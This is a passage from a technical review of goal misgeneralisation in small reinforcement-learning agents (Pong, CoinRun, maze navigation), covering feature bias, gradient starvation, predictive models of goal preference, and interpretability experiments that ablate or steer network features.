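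By the definitions used here, the invisible-opponent test therefore shows a capability failure. The frozen-opponent test could still show goal misgeneralisation, but a losing score is not enough to establish it. Researchers would need to record whether the agent's paddle reliably stops level with the frozen one. They could also freeze the opponent at the wrong height and watch what the agent does as the ball approaches. If the agent corrects its position at the last moment, it was using the opponent as a clue to the ball. If it stays level with the opponent while the ball passes in plain view, "stay level" describes its behaviour better.

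The problem was worse for some agents than for others. IMPALA still won when the opponent froze, by 6 points instead of 9, so it must have had another way to track the ball.

### Training on altered pictures

Training on more varied images may help a policy that fails on unfamiliar ones. One method is to vary the scene during training, as with the randomised floor and wall textures in the maze. Cherepanov and colleagues' tests with different backgrounds show how much this can help.

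| Training background | Test background | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 98.9% | 61.2% |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 18.8% | 2.0% |
| Black | 128 different images | 93.3% | 50.2% |
| One image | Another image | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Three images | Another image | None | None |

Training on three plain background colours prevented most of the performance loss on three new ones. Training on even a single background image worked much better than training on plain black, presumably because an image contains many colours and edges that the agent must learn to ignore. On a black background, a filter can detect objects by responding to any bright patch, but a purple background makes the whole screen bright.

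Image augmentation does something similar without changing the game. The training program alters copies of the recorded images, for instance by shifting them a few pixels or pasting coloured rectangles over them, and trains the network to respond to the copies as it would to the originals. The alteration must not change which action is right. In Cherepanov and colleagues' game, coloured rectangles improved PPO's results on seven of the eight hardest picture changes, though large losses remained. Random cropping and resizing stopped PPO from learning the game at all. The researchers attribute this to the agent's need for exact screen positions to judge the distance to a cliff. Three other methods, DrQ, SVEA and CURL, also failed to learn, but they use different training algorithms, so their failure is weaker evidence against moving the image.

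Most of this work uses simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, added graded visual distractions to a standard set of these tasks, because success on the plain versions gave researchers little information about how robots would learn from cameras. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, trained agents only on clean images, then tested them under seven kinds of distraction, including changes of background, lighting and camera position.

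Some agents plan by encoding each image as a list of numbers and using a learned model to predict how the list will change after each action. An unfamiliar background distorts the first list. The model predicts each later list from the one before it, so the errors can grow with every step of the plan.

VIGOR trains against both problems. It shifts all the training images slightly and, for half of them, also blends in an unrelated picture. One part of the training penalises any difference in direction between the two encodings of the same frame:

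loss = ‖ z_strong / ‖z_strong‖ − z_weak / ‖z_weak‖ ‖²

Here z_weak is the encoding of the shifted image, and z_strong is the encoding of the shifted image with another picture blended in. Training treats z_weak as fixed, so only z_strong moves towards the other. A second loss starts the model's predictions from an altered image and compares each predicted step with the encoding of the image that actually followed, with only a slight shift applied.

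Park and colleagues applied this to a planning agent called TD-MPC2. Its average score under distraction rose from 599 to 778 out of 1,000 on the simulated bodies, and from 40 to 132 on simulated robot-arm tasks. The best rival methods scored 752 and 92. These averages cover only distracted scenes, so they do not measure how much of the original loss the training recovered. When they applied strong alteration to every image instead of half, the agent reached only 48% of VIGOR's score on the simulated bodies.

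### Whether better perception corrects a wrong goal

Augmentation can restore a lost skill without changing the agent's goal. Cherepanov and colleagues measured distance and success in a game with no competing target, so even a perfect score could not show that augmentation had corrected a wrong goal.

CoinRun provides more direct evidence. Its training levels already had varied backgrounds and textures, yet the agents ran past a moved coin until the researchers also varied the coin's position during training. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins placed at random in the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

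Changing the picture can help if the proxy is part of it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained their Pong agents, the agents learned to play both the ordinary game and the one with the invisible opponent. If staying level with the opponent counts as a wrong goal, this change corrected it. However, the researchers had to know which object to remove. Ordinary augmentation does not single out objects, so it would not have broken the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball.

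The mouse prefers a yellow gem to a red line, and teaching it to prefer lines would require training mazes that also contain gems, with no reward for reaching them. Randomising the line's colour would stop yellow from predicting reward, but the line would still be the only object in the maze. The mouse could therefore earn full reward by going to anything that was neither wall nor floor, and that rule would not favour a line over a gem.

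## Why training settles on one visual feature

In the yellow-line mazes, going to yellow things and going to lines earn the same reward, so the reward cannot explain why a trained mouse follows one rule and not the other. The explanation has to come from the network and how training changes it.

### What the reward leaves open

As with the scenery in Song and colleagues' linear model, training fixes only the combined attraction of colour and shape, not how much each contributes. A network that relies entirely on colour behaves exactly like one that relies entirely on shape until they encounter something like a yellow gem, which attracts only the network that relies on colour.

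Langosco and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, where the same behaviour can fit several reward functions. In the maze, the designers know the reward function, but the features always occur together, so nothing in training shows which one the reward depends on.

Underspecification affects other kinds of machine learning too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained models in several fields with different random seeds. The retrained models could do equally well on the usual test and still perform differently on shifted data. But chance alone doesn't explain which feature a network comes to rely on, because in many experiments retrained networks mostly rely on the same one, rather than on each about equally often.

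Even very simple training can make an agent rely on one feature more than another. Gradient-based training changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its feature responds. If shape has a response of 2 and colour a response of 1, each step changes the shape weight twice as much. The shape weight also multiplies a response twice as large, so shape gains four times as much attraction per step as colour. If both weights start at zero, shape ends up with four fifths of the total attraction, although the reward did not favour shape over colour. Real networks also change their filters during training, so the split is rarely this exact.

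### Features that networks find easy

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues tested which features image classifiers prefer when all are equally useful. In their training images, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. One label might go with small red squares and another with large green ellipses. They then tested the network on mixed objects, such as a small green square, and used the labels it gave to work out which feature it relied on.

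Three very different types of network, each trained from ten random starting points, all relied overwhelmingly on colour. Two of them did no better than chance when the right answer depended on any other feature. The third made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant feature.

Their explanation is that colour is simpler. In theory, the complexity of a feature is the length of the shortest program that can detect it, which nobody can compute. As a substitute, Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a network had to be to learn each feature with less than 1% error on the training images. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. Earlier theoretical work suggests that the chance of random weights producing a function f is at most about

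2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b are constants. Simple functions therefore take up far more of the space that training searches. In line with this, when the researchers altered the weights of a colour-based network and retrained it on the ambiguous images, it went back to using colour. Networks that had relied on shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour as the alterations grew.

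These complexity figures depend heavily on the images. The dataset shows each shape in six sizes, at up to forty angles and in about a thousand positions, but it uses four plain colours on a black background. This variation in shape images makes squares hard to recognise. The task would be much easier if every square had the same size and angle, as objects in a maze usually do.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured ease differently, by how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the upper layers of an untrained network. Colour was easiest, then shape, then texture, and trained networks preferred them in the same order. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training made shape harder to read from some layers than it had been before.

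More recent work distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts both terms and notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically. In the yellow-line mazes, colour and shape are equally predictive, so any consistent preference must come from availability. The two are not independent in general. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a misleading feature became more available as its correlation with the true label rose. Researchers still disagree about which features networks prefer. For example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the influential claim that networks trained on photographs favour texture.

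### When one feature starves another

When a network learns one feature slightly earlier than others, that lead can grow. The gradient determines how much each training step changes each weight. Once the network gets the right answers from the early feature, little error remains, and the gradient for learning other features can shrink. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect.

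*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) studies this in classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. With two classes, the correction from each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If colour and shape predict the label equally well, the network may learn colour first. In that time p might rise from about 0.5 to 0.99, which shrinks the correction to about a fiftieth of its original size. If the network has not learned shape by then, it has only this much smaller correction to learn it from.

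Formally, feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when a stronger and a weaker feature are linked in a particular way. Their proof assumes a very wide network whose output is roughly linear in its weights, and considers only two classes and two features.

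In another experiment, a small network had to separate two groups of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Neither longer training nor several standard ways of preventing overfitting changed this. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights did help, because it stops the network from becoming so confident that the gradient disappears, so the network can still learn from the vertical axis.

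The theorem does not cover agents trained by reward, but PPO should have a similar effect. The gap between actual and predicted reward drives PPO's updates. Once a mouse reliably reaches the yellow line by following its colour, the critic predicts the reward and this gap shrinks towards zero, so little training signal is left for learning about lines.

### Training on one object and then another

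Brown and Young looked for effects of this kind by training agents on different sequences of goals. The 12 goal objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings, each in black, red or blue. Each maze was an 8×8 grid in which every square had a 20% chance of being a wall, and they discarded any maze with unreachable squares. An agent received a 128×128 pixel image. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step.

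They first trained 12 agents, one per object, for 3 million steps each with PPO. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total. They did not use blue objects as second goals because they expected blue to mirror red, since each uses one of the three colour grids. For the modelling, they added 190 agents, whose training mazes could also contain a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. This brought the total to 298.

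The tests added green objects and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. That makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the chance of preferring A to B is

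P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could not have scores like these. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in the rest. Averaged over all 298 agents, these predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This figure leaves out near-ties, which would have lowered it.

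Consistent preferences do not show that an agent represents its goals internally. A filter that responds most strongly to crosses, less to rings, and least to diamonds would also produce consistent scores.

After one stage of training, the agents tended to follow their goal's shape more than its colour, but there were exceptions. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature, and black had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

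Black was a special case because the walls were also black. An agent that headed for anything black would have walked into walls, so the reward did favour shape over colour when the goal was black. Part of shape's average advantage therefore comes from mazes where colour was a worse guide, although red and blue also had less influence than most shapes.

### How early goals persist

Agents kept some of their old preferences after training on a new goal. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had a much stronger preference for blue things and diamonds than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is another case of underspecification. The second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so a preference for them did not lower the agent's reward, and training put no direct pressure on the agent to lose it.

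When both goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned much less about the new one. An agent trained first on a red object of another shape, and then on a red cross, valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The agent with the earlier training could already find the new goal by its colour. The training curves support this explanation, because the reward usually dropped when the goal changed, but did not drop in some sequences where the new goal had a familiar feature.

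Brown and Young consider these results consistent with both gradient starvation and loss of plasticity, a general decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Starvation seems to explain the weak preference for crosses better. The researchers compared two groups of agents trained in two stages, one whose two goals shared a feature and one whose goals did not. Both groups had already been through one stage of training, so a general decline should have affected both, but the preference for the new feature was much weaker when the goals shared another feature.

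The order of the goals also mattered when they shared a feature. A cross often had much less influence if it came second. Reversing the order of goals that shared no features made no strong difference.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts what an agent will pursue from its training history alone. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. Each object has a list of features, φ, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has and a 0 for each it lacks. Its value to the agent is

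v = φ · Sw

Here w contains the ten simulated numbers, called latent variables, and S is the saliency matrix. A large number on the diagonal of S makes the corresponding feature gain value quickly. The numbers off the diagonal let training on one feature change the value of another. In the fitted model, for instance, training on diamonds raises the value of circles and lowers the value of rings.

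If the object is alone in the maze, the chance that the agent reaches it is

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The simulated training increases P + τh(P), where h(P) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its uncertainty that is highest at P = 0.5. Without this term, v would keep growing forever. The number τ sets how much the term counts, and the gradient is

(1 − τv) × P(1 − P) × Sᵀφ

The gradient reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so the goal's value settles there. The gradient also becomes small as P approaches 1, much as in gradient starvation.

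Geometrically, the weights that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, which is a line if there are only two features. Every update moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, at right angles to this hyperplane. Training therefore ends at the nearest point on it:

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

This is a projection. A second stage projects the result onto the hyperplane for the new goal. The formula assumes that training converges and that there are no distractors, which would push w in other directions.

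Suppose there is one colour and one shape, S = diag(1, 2), the weights start at zero and 1/τ = 4. The training goal has both features, so φ = (1, 1) and Sᵀφ = (1, 2), whose squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. The trained weights are

w = (4/5) × (1, 2) = (0.8, 1.6)

Multiplying by S again gives a value of 0.8 for colour and 3.2 for shape. The goal has both features, so its value is their sum, 4.

| Object alone in the maze | Value | Chance of reaching it |
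|---|---|---|
| Matches colour and shape | 4 | e^4 / (1 + e^4) = 98.2% |
| Matches shape only | 3.2 | e^3.2 / (1 + e^3.2) = 96.1% |
| Matches colour only | 0.8 | e^0.8 / (1 + e^0.8) = 69.0% |

Shape gets four fifths of the value because its saliency counts twice, once when training changes the weight and again when the weight affects behaviour. If the saliency of colour rose from 1 to 2, the two features would share the value equally and shape would fall from 3.2 to 2. Because of this fall, colour starves shape in this model by Pezeshki and colleagues' definition.

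The same arithmetic reproduces the effects of two-stage training. Suppose red has a saliency of 1, and diamonds and crosses each have a saliency of 2. After training on a red diamond, red is worth 0.8 and diamonds 3.2. When training switches to a red cross, the cross starts at 0.8 because it is red, and its value must rise by 3.2 to reach 4. One fifth of that increase goes to red and four fifths to crosses.

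| Training sequence | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.44 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.44 | 2.56 | 3.2 |

The diamond keeps its value, red becomes stronger, and whichever shape comes second gains less than it would have alone. Had the first goal been a blue diamond, the red cross would have started at zero and the cross shape would have gained the full 3.2. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later appears with the tone. Brown and Young note that their method resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, which explains blocking in much the same way.

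The researchers fitted the method to real agents by adjusting S, τ and a common starting weight until the simulated preferences matched the observed ones as closely as possible. The fit uses 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Its predicted probabilities diverged from the observed ones by 0.151 on average. The divergence was 0.368 when all three outcomes were predicted to be equally likely, and 0.092 when a separate score was fitted for every object and agent without using the training history.

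After the researchers fitted the method only to single-stage agents, it also predicted two-stage agents with an error of 0.185. Using only the last stage was clearly worse, with an error of 0.204 on the full data. Ignoring only the order of the stages raised the error from 0.151 to 0.153, so either the order explains little of the overall variation or the method does not capture its effects well.

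### One number for attraction and competence

With two objects in the maze, the method treats "reached neither" as a third option whose value is always zero:

P(reach A) = e^(v_A) / (1 + e^(v_A) + e^(v_B))

P(reach neither) = 1 / (1 + e^(v_A) + e^(v_B))

The method can represent weak attraction and poor navigation only by lowering the objects' values, so it cannot tell them apart. In the example above, the agent fails to reach the colour-only match 31% of the time, and the formula would be the same if the agent were strongly attracted to the object but often got lost.

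Brown and Young report that agents trained on more varied features pursued more objects. But two-stage agents had also trained for twice as long, so better navigation could explain some of the difference between them and single-stage agents. The fitted τ was 0.698, which puts the value of a fully learned goal at about 1.43 and the chance of reaching it alone at 81%. Brown and Young describe the agents as moderately effective on this basis, but the missing 19% could come from either indifference or poor movement.

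Setting the value of failure to zero is harmless, because only differences between values affect the probabilities. The method makes a stronger assumption when it treats failure as a third option alongside the two objects. Suppose an agent reaches A in 45% of episodes, B in 5% and neither in 50%. The method implies that the agent would reach B with probability 5 / (5 + 50), or about 9%, if B were the only object. But an agent that gets stuck in half of all mazes, and otherwise goes to whichever object it prefers, would reach B about 50% of the time if B were alone. Single-object tests would distinguish these explanations, but all 276 test settings had two objects.

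The good fit therefore shows that one value per feature can summarise much of what these agents did, but it does not show that attraction and navigation depend on the same features in the network, or that training changes them together. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives better evidence on this for its own agents, because its separate scores for the proxy goal show that most low-scoring agents could still navigate. Brown and Young could add a separate number for each agent's competence and check whether the predictions improve.

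When they compared only the two objects and excluded episodes that ended at neither, their method identified the preferred object in 79% of clear cases. That is a fairer measure of how well it predicts target choice than the 88% they report with failures included.

### Colour in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute their agents' preferences mainly to colour, and to the colour grid each agent happened to use. The experiments differ in several ways that could have affected these results.

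| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5×5 | 8×8 |
| Image | 64×64 pixels | 128×128 pixels |
| Width of one square | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goals | Mainly yellow or white lines | Four shapes in black, red or blue |
| Shapes in the main tests | Line and gem | Six shapes |
| Agents per training set-up | 100, or 512 for white lines | 1 |

Resolution probably explains little of this conflict. Brown and Young's images have four times as many pixels, but their mazes are also larger, so each object is only slightly bigger. Shape was visible in both experiments, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes.

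The objects are a more likely cause. Brown and Young drew every cross at the same size and angle, and each maze square is 16 pixels wide. Their network's first filters move across the image four pixels at a time, so they receive the same pattern wherever the cross is. A fixed pattern is much easier to learn than the rotated and resized shapes in Scimeca and colleagues' images. Lines and gems also have fixed designs, but a thin line covers fewer pixels than a gem, and 64 pixels do not divide evenly into five squares. The two groups also used different networks, and some patterns may be easier for one network to learn than for the other.

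Shape's advantage over colour varies even among Brown and Young's shapes. The diagonal entries of SSᵀ measure how strongly each feature affects generalisation in the fitted model. They are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus sign, and 3.5 for the diamond, compared with 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. If Brown and Young had trained only on diamonds, they might have concluded that colour usually has the stronger effect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's line and gem are also only two shapes, and a cross might have changed their result.

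The choice of colours could matter just as much. Yellow uses two grids, so a yellow gem can stay visible in a grid where a red or green line disappears. Brown and Young's red and blue each use only one, so what an agent can detect depends on the floor. On a white floor, red and blue objects would both be dark in the green grid. An agent that relied on this grid could not distinguish a red cross from a blue one and could go only by shape. Its apparent preference for shape would then come from the choice of grid, as some colour preferences did in the 2023 experiment.

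The fitted model only partly supports this idea. In the model, black is similar to red, blue and green, which makes sense because a black object on a white floor is dark in every grid. But training on red slightly lowers the estimated value of blue, whereas agents that relied on the green grid alone would treat the two colours alike.

Chance is harder to rule out for individual agents than for the overall pattern. Brown and Young trained each agent with one random seed, so another agent trained on a red diamond might not prefer red things as strongly. The averages are more reliable because they combine many training sequences, but the single-stage results for crosses come from only three agents, one per colour. The fitted strengths draw on all 298, so a single unusual seed is unlikely to explain the cross's lead.

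A direct test would put Brown and Young's crosses and diamonds into Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 5×5 maze, with the original network and 100 seeds for each goal. If crosses still outweighed colour, the objects would be the likely cause. If colour outweighed crosses, the researchers could change the palette, the floor and the network one at a time.

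## Whether targets and skills use the same features inside the network

Brown and Young's model gives each feature a single value for both how strongly an object attracts an agent and how well the agent reaches it. To find out whether a real network combines the two, researchers have to examine its activations (the numbers it computes for a given image) and test the effect of changing some of them.

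### Shared, separate and mixed accounts

On the shared account, the network uses the same features to choose targets and to move. For example, a filter that responds to bright streaks in the green grid might help a mouse both find a yellow line and tell corridors from walls. A colour change that stops this filter from responding should then damage both abilities. On the separate account, the network uses different features for each, so it should be possible to remove either ability and leave the other intact.

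Targets and skills could also share only some features. Both may depend on the same early layers, which detect colours and edges, while later layers use the results separately for each. The effect of a visual shift would then depend on which layers it disrupts.

| Account | Damage to an early colour filter | Damage to a later target feature | Damage to a later wall or obstacle feature |
|---|---|---|---|
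| Shared | Harms both | Harms both | Harms both |
| Separate | Harms one | Harms target choice | Harms movement |
| Mixed | Harms both | Harms target choice | Harms movement |

These predictions are hard to test because an agent that has lost its target can look like one that has lost its movement skill. This may have happened with the blue lines. A fair test therefore needs an agent that still has something to move toward when its usual target is gone.

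### Decoded, used and needed

Researchers usually predict the cheese's position from a network's activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. A successful probe shows that the position can be decoded, but not that the network uses it. The position is also in the original image, and much of the image's information survives the first few layers whether or not it matters to the policy.

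To show that the network uses the feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the mouse's moves change. The network may still not need the feature, because other features may carry the same information. Testing that requires removing the feature and seeing whether the mouse can still find the cheese.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied an agent with about 5 million weights in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent received a symbolic description of the game instead of an image. Linear probes accurately predicted the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes on the raw observation did just as well, since the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Without this comparison, the accuracy of the probes on activations might have looked like evidence of an internal goal. But pushing the activations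 in the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

### Blinding an agent to one obstacle

The clearest evidence that researchers can remove part of a skill comes from CoinRun. In 2020, a research group analysed the network of its published agent, which also ran past coins that had been moved. The group had trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its actor and critic share every layer except the last, so an edit in the middle of the network affects both.

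The researchers estimated how much each activation in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to the critic's estimate of success. They then looked for combinations of channels that tended to contribute together. A channel is the grid of responses that one filter produces across the image. Some combinations were easy to interpret, including ones that responded to buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

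To blind the agent to one of these, they changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the corresponding direction in the activations. If a is the list of activations at one position and v is the direction for buzzsaws, the next layer in effect receives

a′ = a − [(a · v) / ‖v‖²] × v

For example, if there are two channels, with a = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then a′ = (0, 4). The edit removes the buzzsaw signal and leaves the other channel unchanged. In the real network, each direction lay almost entirely in one channel, so the edit was nearly the same as deleting that channel.

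The researchers ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

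Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly changed other kinds of failure. The agent still finished about 87% of levels, so it could still run, jump and avoid enemies. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased collisions with right-moving ones, from 12 levels to 97. Part of this increase may come from how enemies were labelled, because they can turn around. The network therefore uses different features for different obstacles, and a skill such as "getting through the level" is a collection of abilities that can fail one at a time.

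The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, however. When the researchers instead left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the agent failed at them in 32.20% of levels. The edit moved the failure rate only about 39% of the way from 0.37% to that figure, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeated editing raised that share to around 50%, but the researchers could not go further without harming the agent's other abilities. The remaining buzzsaw signals evidently overlap with features that those abilities also use. This is some evidence for the mixed account, even within the movement skill.

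The experiment provides less evidence about goals. The edited agent still ran to the right, but it may not need to detect a target to do that. The researchers removed the features for detecting two kinds of hazard, so neither edit shows how losing a target feature would affect the agent's jumps.

The effects of removing the coin feature would also be hard to interpret. The original game draws two grey squares in the top left corner of the image to show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. The channels that respond to coins also respond strongly to the left-hand square when it is white, which means the agent is running right at full speed. The network can distinguish the two by position, because coins never appear in the left half of the image. But deleting these channels everywhere would remove part of the agent's information about its own speed along with the coin, so worse jumping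 after the edit would not show that the agent needs to see coins in order to jump.

### Early layers and varied levels

Most of the features the researchers could interpret were in the third layer. The earliest layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour arrangements, which were enough to identify the few images the game uses for its objects. Later layers seemed to combine several objects in ways that were hard to follow.

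If that is right, it helps explain why a small change in appearance can do so much damage. A buzzsaw feature in the third layer may be separate from the coin feature, but both receive their input from the same small set of colour patterns, and a new palette could disrupt many of these at once. The third-layer edits could not reveal this dependence because they left the earlier layers untouched. A comparable test would remove one early colour pattern and count every kind of failure, including failures to pursue a target.

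The network sometimes misidentified objects even in ordinary levels. On one frame, the critic's estimate of the chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin beside a wall. On another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the agent's grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, looked like a buzzsaw. These errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. If a change of colours had made them permanent, they might have affected the actor too.

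Interpretable features also depended on varied training. The researchers trained two networks for each number of levels tested, and two people judged whether each network's features made sense. The table shows their average ratings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

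When the network was trained on 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly as the agent approached the end, as if the network had memorised how long each level took, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The researchers proposed that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of detail when the training data varies at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but uses only a handful of images for them, which would explain why the object features were interpretable and the colour features were not. The researchers considered the hypothesis highly unproven. The ratings were subjective, the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

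Agents that learn the same game may therefore differ in whether their goals and skills use the same features. An agent that has memorised 100 levels may have neither a coin feature nor a buzzsaw feature, and its apparent goal and its skill could both depend on the same scenery. An agent trained on 100,000 levels is more likely to detect each object separately, because the objects appear in different combinations.

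### The coin feature when coins move

Koch and colleagues used the same tools to check how moving the coins affected the coin feature. In ordinary levels, one feature clearly detected coins, and coins usually raised the critic's estimate. When the coins were moved, they generally no longer raised this estimate. Coins still appeared among the strongest examples for several features, but often together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. Koch and colleagues called these results somewhat inconclusive.

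One of the researchers who built the tools gave several reasons to be cautious. The published network was trained on the original CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks the speed squares in the corner. The test images therefore differed more from the training images than Koch and colleagues had realised. The coin feature also responds to one of those squares, so its behaviour could have changed even if the coins had stayed in place.

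They had also used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure how much those features mattered, so the old coin feature might have been present but too weak to be chosen. A better test would choose the features in ordinary levels and then measure the same ones with the coins moved. If the coin feature's contribution fell, the cause could be a failure of detection, in which early layers respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or later layers could be giving the same response less weight.

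The pictures used to label each feature could also mislead, because they are the images that produced the strongest responses. A feature that responds only slightly more strongly when a coin is present could still have a coin in nearly all of its strongest examples.

This agent shows that detecting an object is not enough to make an agent pursue it, whatever happened to the coin feature when the coins were moved. In ordinary levels, the network had a coin feature that contributed to the critic's estimate, yet the agent ran past coins once they were moved. Someone who had found the feature before that test might reasonably have concluded that the agent's goal was to get the coin.

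### Redirecting the mouse

The cheese maze is better suited to testing targets, because the mouse has two places to go. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, this mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged.

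Using three distances in each maze, Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for walking distance. An agent that only minimized the length of its route would ignore the straight-line distance. This suggests that the mouse's choice of target depends partly on how near the cheese looks in the image.

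About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that responded most strongly where the cheese was. To check whether the network used them, they ran it on one maze but replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels mainly encode the cheese's location, the replacement should affect the network's output only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze.

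In 200 mazes, replacing the channels with those from another maze changed the mouse's most likely move at the junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the network uses these channels to locate the cheese. They probably also carry other information about the maze, since replacing them sometimes changed the move even when the cheese was in the same place.

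A second comparison, which included 11 randomly chosen channels, measured the average change in move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. All four changes are small, presumably because in most squares the mouse is in a corridor with one sensible way forward. But replacing the cheese-tracking channels had more effect than replacing random ones even when the cheese was in the same place. Either the cheese-tracking channels carry more than the cheese's position, or, as the researchers thought possible, they happened to pick channels that affect the mouse's moves more in general.

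The researchers then tried to steer the mouse to an empty square of their choice by setting one activation in one of these channels to 5.5 at the corresponding position. The mouse often headed for that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, and nobody had trained the network to respond to such a change. The mouse still followed corridors, so the edit changed its destination but left much of its navigation intact.

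The control was only partial. Mini and colleagues measured it with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the chosen square:

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_(t−1) | s_(t−1))]^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps, and π(a | s) is the probability of the correct move a in position s. On 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. These averages are not the rates at which the mouse reached its new target. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the end with a probability of 0.647^10, or about 1.3%. At 0.695 per step, that probability would be about 2.6%. The true success rate could be much higher, because P excludes mice that arrive after a detour. Results varied a great deal between squares, and those far from the usual route to the top right corner were the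 hardest to target.

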